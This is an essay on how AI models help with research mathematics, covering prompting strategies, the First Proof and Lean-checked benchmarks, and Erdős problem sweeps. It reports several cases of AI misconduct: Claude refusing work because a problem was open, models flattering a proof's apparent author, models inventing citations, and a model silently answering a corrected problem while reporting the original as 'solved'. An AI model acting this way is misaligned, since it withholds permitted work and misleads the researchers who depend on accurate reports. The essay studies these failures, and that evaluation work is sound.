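The AdaBoost algorithm builds an accurate classifier out of crude rules. It keeps a weight on every training example. In each round it picks the rule that does best on the weighted examples, then raises the weight of the examples that rule got wrong and lowers the rest, so that each group has half the total weight. In 2012 Cynthia Rudin, Robert Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked whether the weights always approach a repeating cycle. They don't always, but finding the counterexample took roughly two weeks and more than a hundred queries to GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and checking it took more than another month.

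The counterexample joins two small systems, A and B, that compete for updates. Whichever system is further from a shared cycle wins the next five rounds, called a burst, and moves closer to the cycle while the other waits. A burst shrinks A's distance by a factor of about 0.3074 and B's by about 0.4515. For the two distances to stay in balance, A has to win a fraction of the bursts equal to

log 0.4515 / (log 0.3074 + log 0.4515) ≈ 0.403.

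The fraction is irrational with the exact factors in place of these decimals. If the weights approached a repeating cycle, the pattern of wins would eventually repeat, and A's share of the wins would be a ratio of whole numbers. The first version needed 10³⁰ training examples to start from equal weights. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra later helped cut this number to 2,500.

Wang first posed the question to three models in a single prompt. Claude regularly refused because the problem was open, and Gemini Deep Think often claimed solutions with flaws that the models themselves could spot at once. When told that it "must keep pushing", a model made further attempts but no real progress. After about ten failures, Wang started asking Claude to summarise the attempts and suggest directions. In the fifth summary, Claude suggested either building a counterexample from two competing systems or proving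 that none could exist. Wang reports that GPT-5.4 Pro produced the construction when told explicitly to pursue the disproof.

The transcripts don't fully match this account. The prompt that Wang reprints sets out paths to both a proof and a disproof, suggests that the disproof is likelier to succeed, and then instructs the model to focus on whichever it finds most tractable. GPT-5.4 Pro first attempted the proof several times, then tried several counterexamples that failed before finding one that worked. The explicit instruction may have come in a message that Wang doesn't reprint.

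More importantly, the later prompts gave the model most of a strategy as well as a direction. In an earlier reply, GPT-5.4 Pro had shown that AdaBoost can split into two competing systems and that an irrational ratio between their rates would rule out a cycle. The only missing piece was an actual pair of such systems. Wang concludes that the model can try many approaches to the same conclusion but struggles to switch from proving to disproving. The transcripts fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that the model had a nearly complete plan and many chances to carry it out.

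A shorter hint seems to have worked for Ryan O'Donnell, a theoretical computer scientist. *Even more on AI and math*, a blog post by one of his colleagues, describes a problem the colleague first posted in 2015. The colleague had made only partial progress on it with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. O'Donnell gave the same model the problem and suggested trying to prove NP-hardness first. It returned a proof on the first try, after nearly an hour.

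An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and the usual proof translates a known hard problem, such as satisfiability, into the new one. NP-hardness was one of two likely answers to the question, and O'Donnell chose it for the hint because models seemed likely to be better at such proofs. The hint therefore drew on O'Donnell's judgement of the model, and the problem was outside O'Donnell's specialism. The colleague credits O'Donnell's "prompting skills", but a single success after someone else's failure could also be chance, and the two prompts may have differed in other ways.

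The model's proof ran to more than seven pages, and the colleague found it so hard to follow that writing a new one seemed easier. The new proof takes two pages and gives a slightly stronger result. The colleague notes that knowing which way the problem would come out helped here too.

### Starting with an easier version

The physicist Alex Lupsasca reports in the GPT-5 collection that asking the model an easier question first changed its answer to a harder one. Lupsasca asked GPT-5 for the symmetries of an equation that describes an unchanging field around a rotating black hole, meaning the transformations that turn every solution into another solution. GPT-5 failed to find them when asked directly. Lupsasca then asked about the same equation in flat space, where there is no black hole. GPT-5 solved that version and then found the black-hole symmetries, which Lupsasca had already published.

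The flat version is the familiar Laplace equation for fields that are symmetric about an axis. Its solutions remain solutions after a shift along the axis or a change of scale. A less obvious symmetry inverts space in a sphere, shifts it along the axis and inverts it again, with a suitable rescaling of the field.

The warm-up is closer to the full problem than it looks. Take a black hole of mass M and rotation a, and let r and θ be the usual distance and angle coordinates. If

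ρ = √(r² − 2Mr + a²) · sin θ and z = (r − M) · cos θ,

then the black-hole equation, written in terms of ρ and z, is exactly the flat one. Each flat symmetry therefore gives a black-hole symmetry by a change of variables.

In Lupsasca's case, the warm-up gave GPT-5 the symmetries in a simpler notation and implied that the harder equation had some worth finding. Choosing flat space as the starting point took expert knowledge. The case is often taken to show that warming up itself helps a model, much as it might help a student. This is somewhat plausible, because a model's later tokens depend on everything already in the conversation, including its own correct working. An unrelated exercise of similar difficulty would be a fairer test of that effect, and repeated attempts without any warm-up would show how often GPT-5 could solve the problem unaided.

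### Attaching papers

Woodruff and colleagues found that attaching relevant papers made Gemini much better at constructing correct proofs in specialised areas. They also suggest asking the model to list every outside theorem its proof needs, then looking up the exact statements and pasting them in before asking for the final version. This guards against misremembered theorems and gives the researcher a list of sources to credit.

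A paper attached to a prompt contains only what its authors knew when they wrote it. Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi, a computer scientist in Tokyo, gave Gemini a 1998 paper by Alexander Schrijver and asked it to improve the main bound. The paper concerns graphs with two sides of n vertices each, in which every vertex has k neighbours on the other side. A perfect matching pairs up all the vertices along edges. Schrijver had proved that such a graph has at least ((k − 1)ᵏ⁻¹/kᵏ⁻²)ⁿ perfect matchings, which is (4/3)ⁿ for k = 3. He had also suggested that a sharper bound might be possible.

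In its first attempt, Gemini misread Schrijver's proof and cited some wrong papers. After several rounds it gave a correct argument for a slight improvement. Kawarabayashi posted the result, and the mathematician Leonid Gurvits replied that his own published work had already answered the question. Neither Gemini nor Kawarabayashi had found that work, although Gemini's proof relied on a different paper by Gurvits. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* now notes that the new argument still proves a slightly stronger statement in one respect. The prompt had presented the question as it stood in 1998 and included no question about later work.

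### Separate conversations for solving and criticising

Wang used GPT-5.4 Pro as the solver and Claude as the critic. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs, often in long conversations, while Claude read the accumulated attempts in a fresh conversation each time and recommended what to do next. Wang observed that the solver tended to persist with a direction it had started on, while the critic was far more likely to change course.

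A model conditions its answer on the earlier text in a conversation, which is why a warm-up helps and why a fresh conversation, without the model's earlier mistakes, should help too. But Wang's critic was also a different model with a different task, and its first four rounds of advice led nowhere. Some of the benefit may have come from having a faster model available. GPT-5.4 Pro took 29 minutes per response on average, and Claude could summarise the earlier work while other attempts were still running.

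When Wang asked the models to find faults in the draft proof, they sometimes objected to correct steps. Wang therefore had them check the criticisms in new conversations before giving any to the solver. This reduced false claims of correctness but didn't catch every error.

In 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers worried about the opposite failing, agreeing too easily. He had tried GPT-5 as a research partner for the GPT-5 collection and remarked that, when given a vague idea for a proof, the model tended to agree that it worked when it didn't. A vague idea is especially risky because it leaves room for the model to write plausible details around a step that fails.

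The 2026 transcripts show that later models can resist this. In one summary, Claude ranked one approach as the most tractable. It treats AdaBoost as a steady descent on a certain function and tries to show that the process settles down. GPT-5.4 Pro replied that this could not work because, under the problem's assumptions, every round lowers the function by at least a fixed amount, so the function falls without limit and there is no resting point to approach. The objection was correct, but GPT-5.4 Pro had some help from the prompt. Claude had already listed the steady decrease in its summary and warned that a related claim about the function needed careful analysis.

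But the same model later took up the counterexample plan, claimed it could settle the problem, and produced pages of exact polynomials and decimals for a construction that failed. *Even more on AI and math* reports that when O'Donnell and the colleague each asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to criticise the colleague's two-page proof, the colleague's copy was quicker to compliment it, and O'Donnell's was quicker to point out imprecise steps. Both copies accepted the proof in the end. The post doesn't explain the difference, but the model may have responded to signs of whose proof it was. None of these cases repeats Gowers's situation exactly, so they show that false agreement is no longer automatic, but not how common it still is.

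### Lucky runs and hints that contain the answer

People mostly publish the conversations that worked. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported Tao's point that negative results rarely appear while positive ones go viral. The article also describes a log kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, in which only one or two percent of attempts on Erdős problems succeeded.

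Selection of this kind can make a useless hint look decisive. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, whether or not the prompt includes the hint. A researcher who tries once without the hint and then once with it will see a failure followed by a success with probability p(1 − p). If p = 1/2, this happens in a quarter of comparisons. If p = 1/100, it happens in about one in a hundred, but if a thousand people each make the comparison, about ten of them will be able to report that the model failed without the hint and succeeded with it.

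Repeated runs would help show whether a success came from the prompt's wording or from chance, but researchers rarely do them. Epoch AI, a research group, ran GPT-5.4 eleven times on a hard problem that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had designed to defeat AI systems. According to Garry's List, the first ten runs failed and the eleventh succeeded. A researcher who had reworded the prompt after each failure would naturally have credited the eleventh wording. In the ten runs on problem 1196, by contrast, the success rate was so high that a change of wording could have improved it only slightly.

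A transcript also leaves out much of the model's work. OpenAI shows users only a summary of the reasoning, and the von Mangoldt function, the central ingredient of the proof, doesn't appear in the summary from Price's conversation. According to a comment on Bloom's page, the summary shows that the model took up the idea of a random chain early on, dropped it to look for counterexamples, and then came back to it. Another commenter continued the conversation and asked GPT-5.4 Pro where the key choice had come from. The answers didn't identify when the model had made that choice, and an explanation a model writes afterwards may be a reconstruction.

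Even a complete record of the reasoning wouldn't show what the model would have done with a different prompt. For AdaBoost, one could test this by repeatedly giving GPT-5.4 Pro the bare 2012 question, with an instruction to disprove it and no mention of competing systems. If the model often succeeded, that would mean the instruction to look for a disproof was enough. If it often failed but succeeded when given the full summary, the summary's mathematics would be mainly responsible for the success. Wang made no controlled comparison of prompts or models.

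## Controlled tests of recall, literature access and instructions

Published transcripts mostly come from successful attempts, and several things usually changed between a failure and the success that followed it. A controlled test fixes the problems, prompt and budget in advance and reports every result. In 2026, researchers ran such tests on several hundred research-level questions. The results make it hard to attribute the models' successes to copied answers. They provide less evidence about whether the models borrowed methods, and almost none about the effect of prompt wording.

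### Keeping the answer out of reach

The simplest design uses problems newer than the model's training cutoff. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports results for five models on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which came out after every model's cutoff. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes RealMath, a benchmark that automatically collects research questions from papers posted after the cutoff. This design keeps the new solutions out of the training data, but a model may still find them by searching the web. An older paper may also contain the same result under another name, a doubt that applies to Bubeck's step-size experiment too.

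When a mathematician has solved a problem but not published the solution, there is no public text of the answer for a model to learn or look up. The organisers still know that the problem has a solution and roughly how hard it is. These problems are scarce, since a typical mathematician might come up with a few suitable ones a year, and each can be used only once because the organisers publish the solutions afterwards.

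Another option is to alter a known problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. For example, Alon's theorem about clique-avoiding codes gives ⌊n/2⌋ as the number of parity checks needed to reject every clique on n vertices. Suppose the question asks only about cliques with an odd number of vertices, three or more. For n = 4 the answer drops from 2 to 1, because the check made of all six edges has three edges inside every triangle. A model that repeated ⌊n/2⌋ would still answer 2.

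Altering the question exposes a copied answer but misses a proof adapted from a remembered method. A model that remembered Alon's method could replace the equation that forces an even number of vertices with one that forces an odd number. The n single vertices all solve the new system. If n is odd and there are too few checks, the total number of solutions is even by the Chevalley–Warning theorem, so there must be another solution, which is a clique that passes every check.

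The remaining design uses open problems and requires the model to write its proof in Lean. There is no known full solution for the model to copy, and Lean can check the proof without a reference answer. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this prevents a model from succeeding by memorising the exact result, but that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. The design also relies on the problem being open and the formal statement matching it.

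### First Proof

In February 2026 Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine others published ten questions from their own research. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted the answers encrypted and released them about a week later. While choosing the questions, they had tested about 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI with data sharing turned off. Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

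This first batch shows little about what models can do alone, because anyone could take part and nobody verified how much help the models had. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* states that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. According to Scientific American, several outside submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked.

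*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the organisers ran entirely themselves. They gave ten new problems to four systems, which had 24 hours and no further interaction. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses from academic teams: ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus (Princeton). Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

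Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, though no single system passed all seven. ProofCouncil passed six, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness five each, and Momus one. Technical faults left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem and corrupted some of Momus's runs. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost $3,186 for the batch, against $117.

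Problem 2 gives the best evidence on borrowing because its contributor, Richard Schwartz of Brown University, deliberately altered a published theorem. In a 2025 paper, Schwartz settled a question that had been open for almost 50 years by proving that a paper strip of width 1 must be longer than √3 to form a Möbius band, which is made by giving the strip a half twist and joining its ends. That proof concerns paper that bends smoothly without stretching. The new problem replaces the paper strip with flat triangles, and the map into space must shorten each triangle's edge on the boundary of the strip and lengthen its other two edges. The task is to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz phrased the problem so that the 2025 paper's results would not apply directly. A system would have to find its own proof, or recognise that the 2025 paper was relevant, understand its argument and adapt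 it to the new problem.

Three systems adapted Schwartz's proof to the altered problem. ProofCouncil's solution never cites Schwartz's paper but follows it line by line in places, even using the same term, "T-patterns", and the same labels, B, T, D and H. The UCLA solution cites two older works on the subject and omits Schwartz. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper as background for the second half of its solution, although it was the first half that followed Schwartz. All three passed, because the organisers had told referees not to mark a correct solution below "minor revisions" for bad citations. Momus applied Schwartz's original theorem directly, although the theorem doesn't cover maps that stretch. Altered problems are designed to expose this mistake.

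The systems could fetch papers during the test, so the resemblance alone doesn't show whether they had memorised Schwartz's proof or looked it up. The solutions were also partly original. The second half of ProofCouncil's solution contains a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

The strongest case for original reasoning is Problem 5, about a randomly shaken string that gets a push whenever its height is zero. Three mathematicians had spent four to five weeks proving that the string can't have more than one long-run statistical state. They considered the push too irregular for the classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for comparing random processes. ProofCouncil controlled the push with a lemma by Khoa Lê and then used Girsanov's theorem. Its proof gives a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human one, and all three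 referees rated it essentially flawless. The tools had been published, but the answer hadn't, and as far as the referees could tell, neither had this way of reaching it.

Some failed answers gave convincing but false references. For Problem 4, contributed by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem practically equivalent to the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that doesn't contain it. For Problem 3, it relied on two lemmas that don't appear in the sources it cited. A slightly weaker form of one of these lemmas is an open conjecture.

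The prompt given to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro asked for "complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement, but this was not enough to get careful citations. It also told the model to "work very hard" and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". That instruction may encourage invented references, since they are an easy way to make a proof look complete. On Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented as complete a proof that misquoted a theorem at the crucial step, while the UCLA harness, which uses the same model, gave an argument with an acknowledged gap. But the harness differs from the plain model in much more than this instruction, and nobody ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the instruction removed.

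First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch in October, which tested five systems on ten more problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven and ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Citations had improved, but they were still adequate much less often than the solutions were correct. The referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

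Wrong answers also lost points in this batch, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the remaining scores. Siege, a harness from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. MerLean, another harness built on OpenAI models, solved four, and Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. The paper also reports a run of its own agent on the same problems after the solutions were public, so the agent had to work offline. Its input also left out the contributors' descriptions of their proofs, which First Proof prints next to the questions.

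### Open problems with machine-checked proofs

First Proof needs about thirty experts for each round. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) avoids this by checking proofs with Lean. It uses 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where mathematicians submit sequences and observations about them. An earlier team had prompted Gemini to pick conjectures that were non-trivial but not famous, and used a Gemini-based agent to write them in Lean. The model being tested can use Lean and some mathematical software but not the internet, and it must prove either the conjecture or its negation. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement and adds no axioms.

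With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the conjectures, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, the models resolved between 29% and 44%. The success rate rose by around ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

The models' training cutoffs came before the earlier team published proofs of some of these conjectures, so the models can't have learned those proofs. Other existing proofs are harder to rule out. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, and Adamczewski thinks that most of the conjectures have received little attention. An "open" conjecture may therefore be one that hardly anyone had tried to resolve, or one with a proof in a paper that never mentions the sequence. Adamczewski also took the formal statements as they were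 and expects that some don't match the conjectures. The mismatched statements would probably be easier to resolve.

Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős uses a similar set-up with much harder problems. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 problems then open on the Erdős site. A human proof or disproof of any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none.

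One of the two was problem 126, which asks about the primes that divide sums of two different members of a set. For the set {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes dividing them are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that for a set of n numbers, the number of these primes grows at least in proportion to log n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than log n. Astra resolved the problem in all four attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it, and they think these include three distinct arguments. Each argument shows that the number of primes is at least a constant times a power of n, with exponents of 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2. This variety is some evidence against recall, because a model repeating one hidden proof would presumably reach the same bound each time.

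The other was problem 74, about infinite graphs that are nearly *bipartite*, meaning that two colours are nearly enough to colour the vertices so that every edge joins vertices of different colours. Erdős, András Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours, however close to bipartite its finite parts were. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the finite parts are close enough to bipartite.

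Further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups brought the total to five and cost over $220,000. One of the additions was problem 1, a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra had already disproved it during the main test, but doing so cost $405, so it didn't count.

Another was the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. Astra's proof of it is new but consists entirely of familiar steps. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. The conjecture states that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, provided n is at least k. The proof counts the ways to list all the vertices and mark one that shares an edge with the first. A graph with m edges has 2m(n − 1)! such marked lists. The proof then shows by induction that a graph that doesn't contain the tree has at most (k − 2)n! of them, so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2,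 as the conjecture requires.

Because the problem was open, Astra could not have copied this proof from a published solution. It could still have learned the techniques, counting one thing in two ways and arguing by induction, which undergraduates also learn, and it would be odd to want a test that excluded this.

### Why the success rates differ

Three models appear in both of the Lean tests. On the integer-sequence conjectures, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of the full set at $50 per conjecture, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resolved 43% and 44% of the 100-conjecture subset at $200 each. None of the three resolved any of the 68 Erdős conjectures at $300 each. The budget was higher for the Erdős conjectures, so most of the gap must come from the problems themselves. Gemini had chosen the integer-sequence conjectures partly because they suited automated proving, whereas Bloom had looked for Erdős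 problems that seemed especially hard, most of which specialists had worked on for decades.

Part of the gap comes from the need to write proofs in Lean. Conjectures about integer sequences mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations, but a proof of an Erdős conjecture may need standard theorems that nobody has yet added to Mathlib. The model then has to prove these in Lean too, within the same $300 budget. It can therefore score zero despite having a correct idea that it couldn't finish formalising.

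First Proof's rate of seven out of ten is higher for several reasons. Every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which limited how difficult it could be. The systems could write ordinary mathematical prose. A problem also counted as solved if any of four systems solved it, while the Lean tests score each model separately. However, the organisers had first tried the problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the final ten had been solved in that time. Without this screening, the rate would probably have been even higher.

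For these reasons, none of the percentages is a good estimate of the chance that a model will solve a particular researcher's problem. A lemma that a specialist expects to prove in a week is closest to the problems in First Proof, and a conjecture that someone noted years ago and nobody followed up is closest to those in the encyclopedia. The Lean tests also don't measure what share of the correct proofs is new in any deeper sense.

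### Giving agents the literature

In a comparison that bears directly on recall, Adamczewski let some agents working on the 100-conjecture subset read 476,000 pure mathematics papers dated up to 2022. This made no difference to the success rate. More elaborate software, which let the model delegate work and keep notes, didn't help either.

If those papers contained answers to many of the conjectures, agents that could search them should have done better. They didn't, which suggests that either there was little to find or the models had already learned what was there. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second is quite possible because papers from before 2022 are old enough to have been in the models' training data.

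The test was also fairly small. At a success rate of 40%, the standard error for 100 conjectures is about five percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result also doesn't contradict Woodruff and colleagues' finding that attaching relevant papers helps. Their researchers chose a few papers for a specialised problem, whereas Adamczewski's agents had to search a huge collection for anything useful on conjectures about which little had been written. The score ignored citations, so it would have missed any improvement in how the agents credited earlier work.

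### Changing the instructions

The most careful recent test of instructions uses engineering problems rather than mathematical ones. For *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a version made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but can't pull down. In the flawed version, a gauge reading puts the left end of the beam 2.84 mm lower, although the other data imply that it rises by 3.49 mm.

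The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt contained no warning about flaws. Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, received 90 flawed problems in total and failed to reject 12. All 12 replies identified the flaw, but 11 of them answered a corrected problem instead. In one, Fable 5.1 pointed out that a gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored the reading, solved the corrected problem and reported the original as "solved".

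Yang and Wang then retested four Anthropic models with a reply form that replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Rejections of flawed problems rose from 12 to 30 out of 30 for Opus 5, from 9 to 30 for Opus 4.8, and from 0 to 15 out of 16 for Sonnet 5, whose run was incomplete. Sonnet 5.5 had already rejected 27 with the old form. But three models solved fewer of the valid problems with the new form. Opus 4.8 fell from 24 to 19, Sonnet 5.5 from 29 to 25, and Sonnet 5 from 11 to 7 out of 16. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also began to reject a few valid problems.

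The evidence for an explicit warning to check for flaws is weaker. Yang and Wang first tested it together with the new form, on nine pairs. Every model that had missed flaws then rejected more of the flawed problems, but five models also rejected more of the valid ones. They later tested the warning and the form separately on five Anthropic models, and each led to 43 rejections out of 45. Those runs took place at different times, so it isn't clear how much either contributes.

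*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 99 ill-posed mathematical questions, which contained contradictions, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model earned credit only if it identified the flaw, and none scored above 50%. The models date from late 2025, so the scores are out of date. *Soohak* also doesn't pair each flawed question with a valid one, so it can't show whether getting better at detecting flaws leads models to solve fewer valid problems.

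A researcher with an open problem is in a similar position, because the conjecture may be false or missing a hypothesis. The usual request for a complete proof doesn't give the model the option of reporting such a flaw or offering a partial proof. Explicitly allowing these answers would plausibly reduce invented lemmas. Going by the engineering results, the model might also produce fewer correct proofs. None of these studies tested this on open problems.

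### An experiment on the wording of prompts

None of these studies shows how the wording of a prompt affects the novelty of a proof. First Proof judged novelty but used one prompt per system. Adamczewski varied the tools and the literature but counted only successes. Yang and Wang varied the instructions, on problems with known answers. No test here changed only the label "open" in a prompt, although researchers often recommend hiding that label.

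Published successes can't fill the gap, partly because so many are reported without the prompt. In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) complains that reports often omit the exact model, the prompt or the software around it, and warns that prompting could become "a secret art, known only to insiders". OpenAI did publish the two-page prompt behind its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in graph theory, but not which version of the model it used. The prompt has independent agents pursue different approaches and others look for flaws in their work. Even a fully documented success wouldn't show whether a different prompt would have worked as well.

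A suitable experiment would mix two kinds of problem. Some would have no public solution, like those of First Proof, so a correct proof couldn't be a copy. The others would have a proof that was published well before the model's training cutoff but is hard to find because it uses another field's vocabulary, like the one for clique-avoiding codes. This second kind would show how often a given prompt wording leads the model to produce a known proof, and whether the model credits it.

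The same model would receive each problem under three prompts that differ in one sentence. One would call the problem open, another would call it an exercise, and the third would omit the sentence. A separate comparison could also ask the model what is already known about the problem. Search would be off throughout, and the budget and the harness (the software around the model) would stay fixed. The harness matters a lot for some models. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, changing only the harness raised the open-weight model GLM 5.2 from 20.7 to 32.0 points out of 42 on the Olympiad problems.

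Every attempt would start in a new conversation, and the different prompts would run in random order over the same days, because results can differ between runs of the same prompt. Yang and Wang found that Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later run with an identical prompt. They could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or the results vary that much.

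Specialists who didn't know which prompt had produced a solution would then sort the results into refusals, wrong proofs, known proofs with credit, known proofs without credit, and proofs they couldn't find in earlier work. Refusals need their own category because hiding the word "open" might only prevent refusals, without changing the share of attempts that are correct.

The experiment would have to be much larger than First Proof. Suppose one wording leads to a correct new proof in 40% of attempts and another in 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 385 problems for each wording. Testing both wordings on the same problems would reduce this number, because each problem's difficulty would affect both results. At $50 per attempt, the full 770 attempts would cost $38,500, much less than Adamczewski and Bloom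 spent on their additional runs.

Specialists' time would be harder to find. Lean could check correctness, but specialists would still have to compare several hundred proofs with the literature. The second batch of First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 solutions, and Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that one of its main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

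## What sweeps of open-problem lists found

Researchers have also tested models on whole lists of open problems. Thomas Bloom's collection of Erdős problems suits this well because it contains hundreds of short questions of widely varying difficulty, many from obscure papers. If the researchers report every attempt, a sweep shows what share of a model's correct answers is new, and in late 2025 that share was small.

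### Ten solutions already in print

The first large sweep looked only for answers that had already been published. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that it began one evening in October 2025, when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site and thought that problem 339 looked too approachable to still be open. The problem starts with a set of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sums of exactly r different members must still make up at least some fixed share of all whole numbers. Their question appeared in a 100-page paper of problems that roughly 700 later works cite, so searching those works by hand for an answer would have been very slow. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and the model found the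 published solution on the first query.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then gave GPT-5 every problem that the site listed as open. Their prompt, which they describe in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, had no advice about any particular problem. They supplied a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and asked the model to look online for full or partial answers even though the site listed the problem as open. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others.

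Some of these finds required mathematical understanding. Problem 1043 concerns the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. It asks whether the region always has a shadow of length at most 2 on some straight line. Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, with an example whose shadows are all longer than 2.386. His answer is a brief aside between two theorems in a paper whose published review does not mention it. Most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check the argument.

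For problem 750, GPT-5 also supplied a missing step. The problem is to find a graph that needs infinitely many colours, even though any m of its vertices include nearly m/2 with no edges between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper with a graph in which any m vertices include a bipartite part with at least (1 − ε)m vertices. The step it added is that the larger side of that part has at least (1 − ε)m/2 vertices and no edges inside it, which gives a partial answer.

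Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, then wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made partial progress on another eleven. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. According to The Decoder, Bloom called it "a dramatic misinterpretation" and explained that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil's post and most of the others disappeared, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

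The word "found" can mean looking up a proof or working one out, but "previously unsolved" fits only working one out. GPT-5's prompt was to search for existing work despite the "open" label, so the ten successes were published papers that it had located. GPT-5 did contribute a new idea to problem 848. Sawhney and Sellke settled the problem by combining that idea with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site. GPT-5's contribution was much smaller than the achievement described in the announcement.

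Sawhney and Sellke found GPT-5's references generally accurate and saw no case in which it pretended to have a correct one, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress. When Guruswami and Gopalan asked the same model for a value rather than a source, it invented a Stack Exchange thread. The instruction to search may explain the difference, because a model that has just opened a paper can copy its title instead of predicting it from memory.

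### How 700 problems became four new solutions

From December 2 to 9, 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Aletheia could answer with its own proof or with a published solution. Its verifier, which checks draft proofs in ordinary language, marked 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, then checked these quickly and left 27 for specialists to examine. Feng and colleagues published the numbers for each stage, on Terence Tao's advice.

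| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems in the sweep | 700 | |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 | 94% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 32% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 21% |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | 4 | 31% |

The other 137 of the 200 graded answers were fundamentally flawed, so an answer that passed the verifier was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The study doesn't show how many correct answers the verifier rejected, because nobody had time to read the 488 rejected answers.

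Even counting the correct answers involved some judgement. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051, which asks whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational. One step read "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply…". Four graders considered this acceptable, but the fifth thought it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The team printed a proof from a different run instead.

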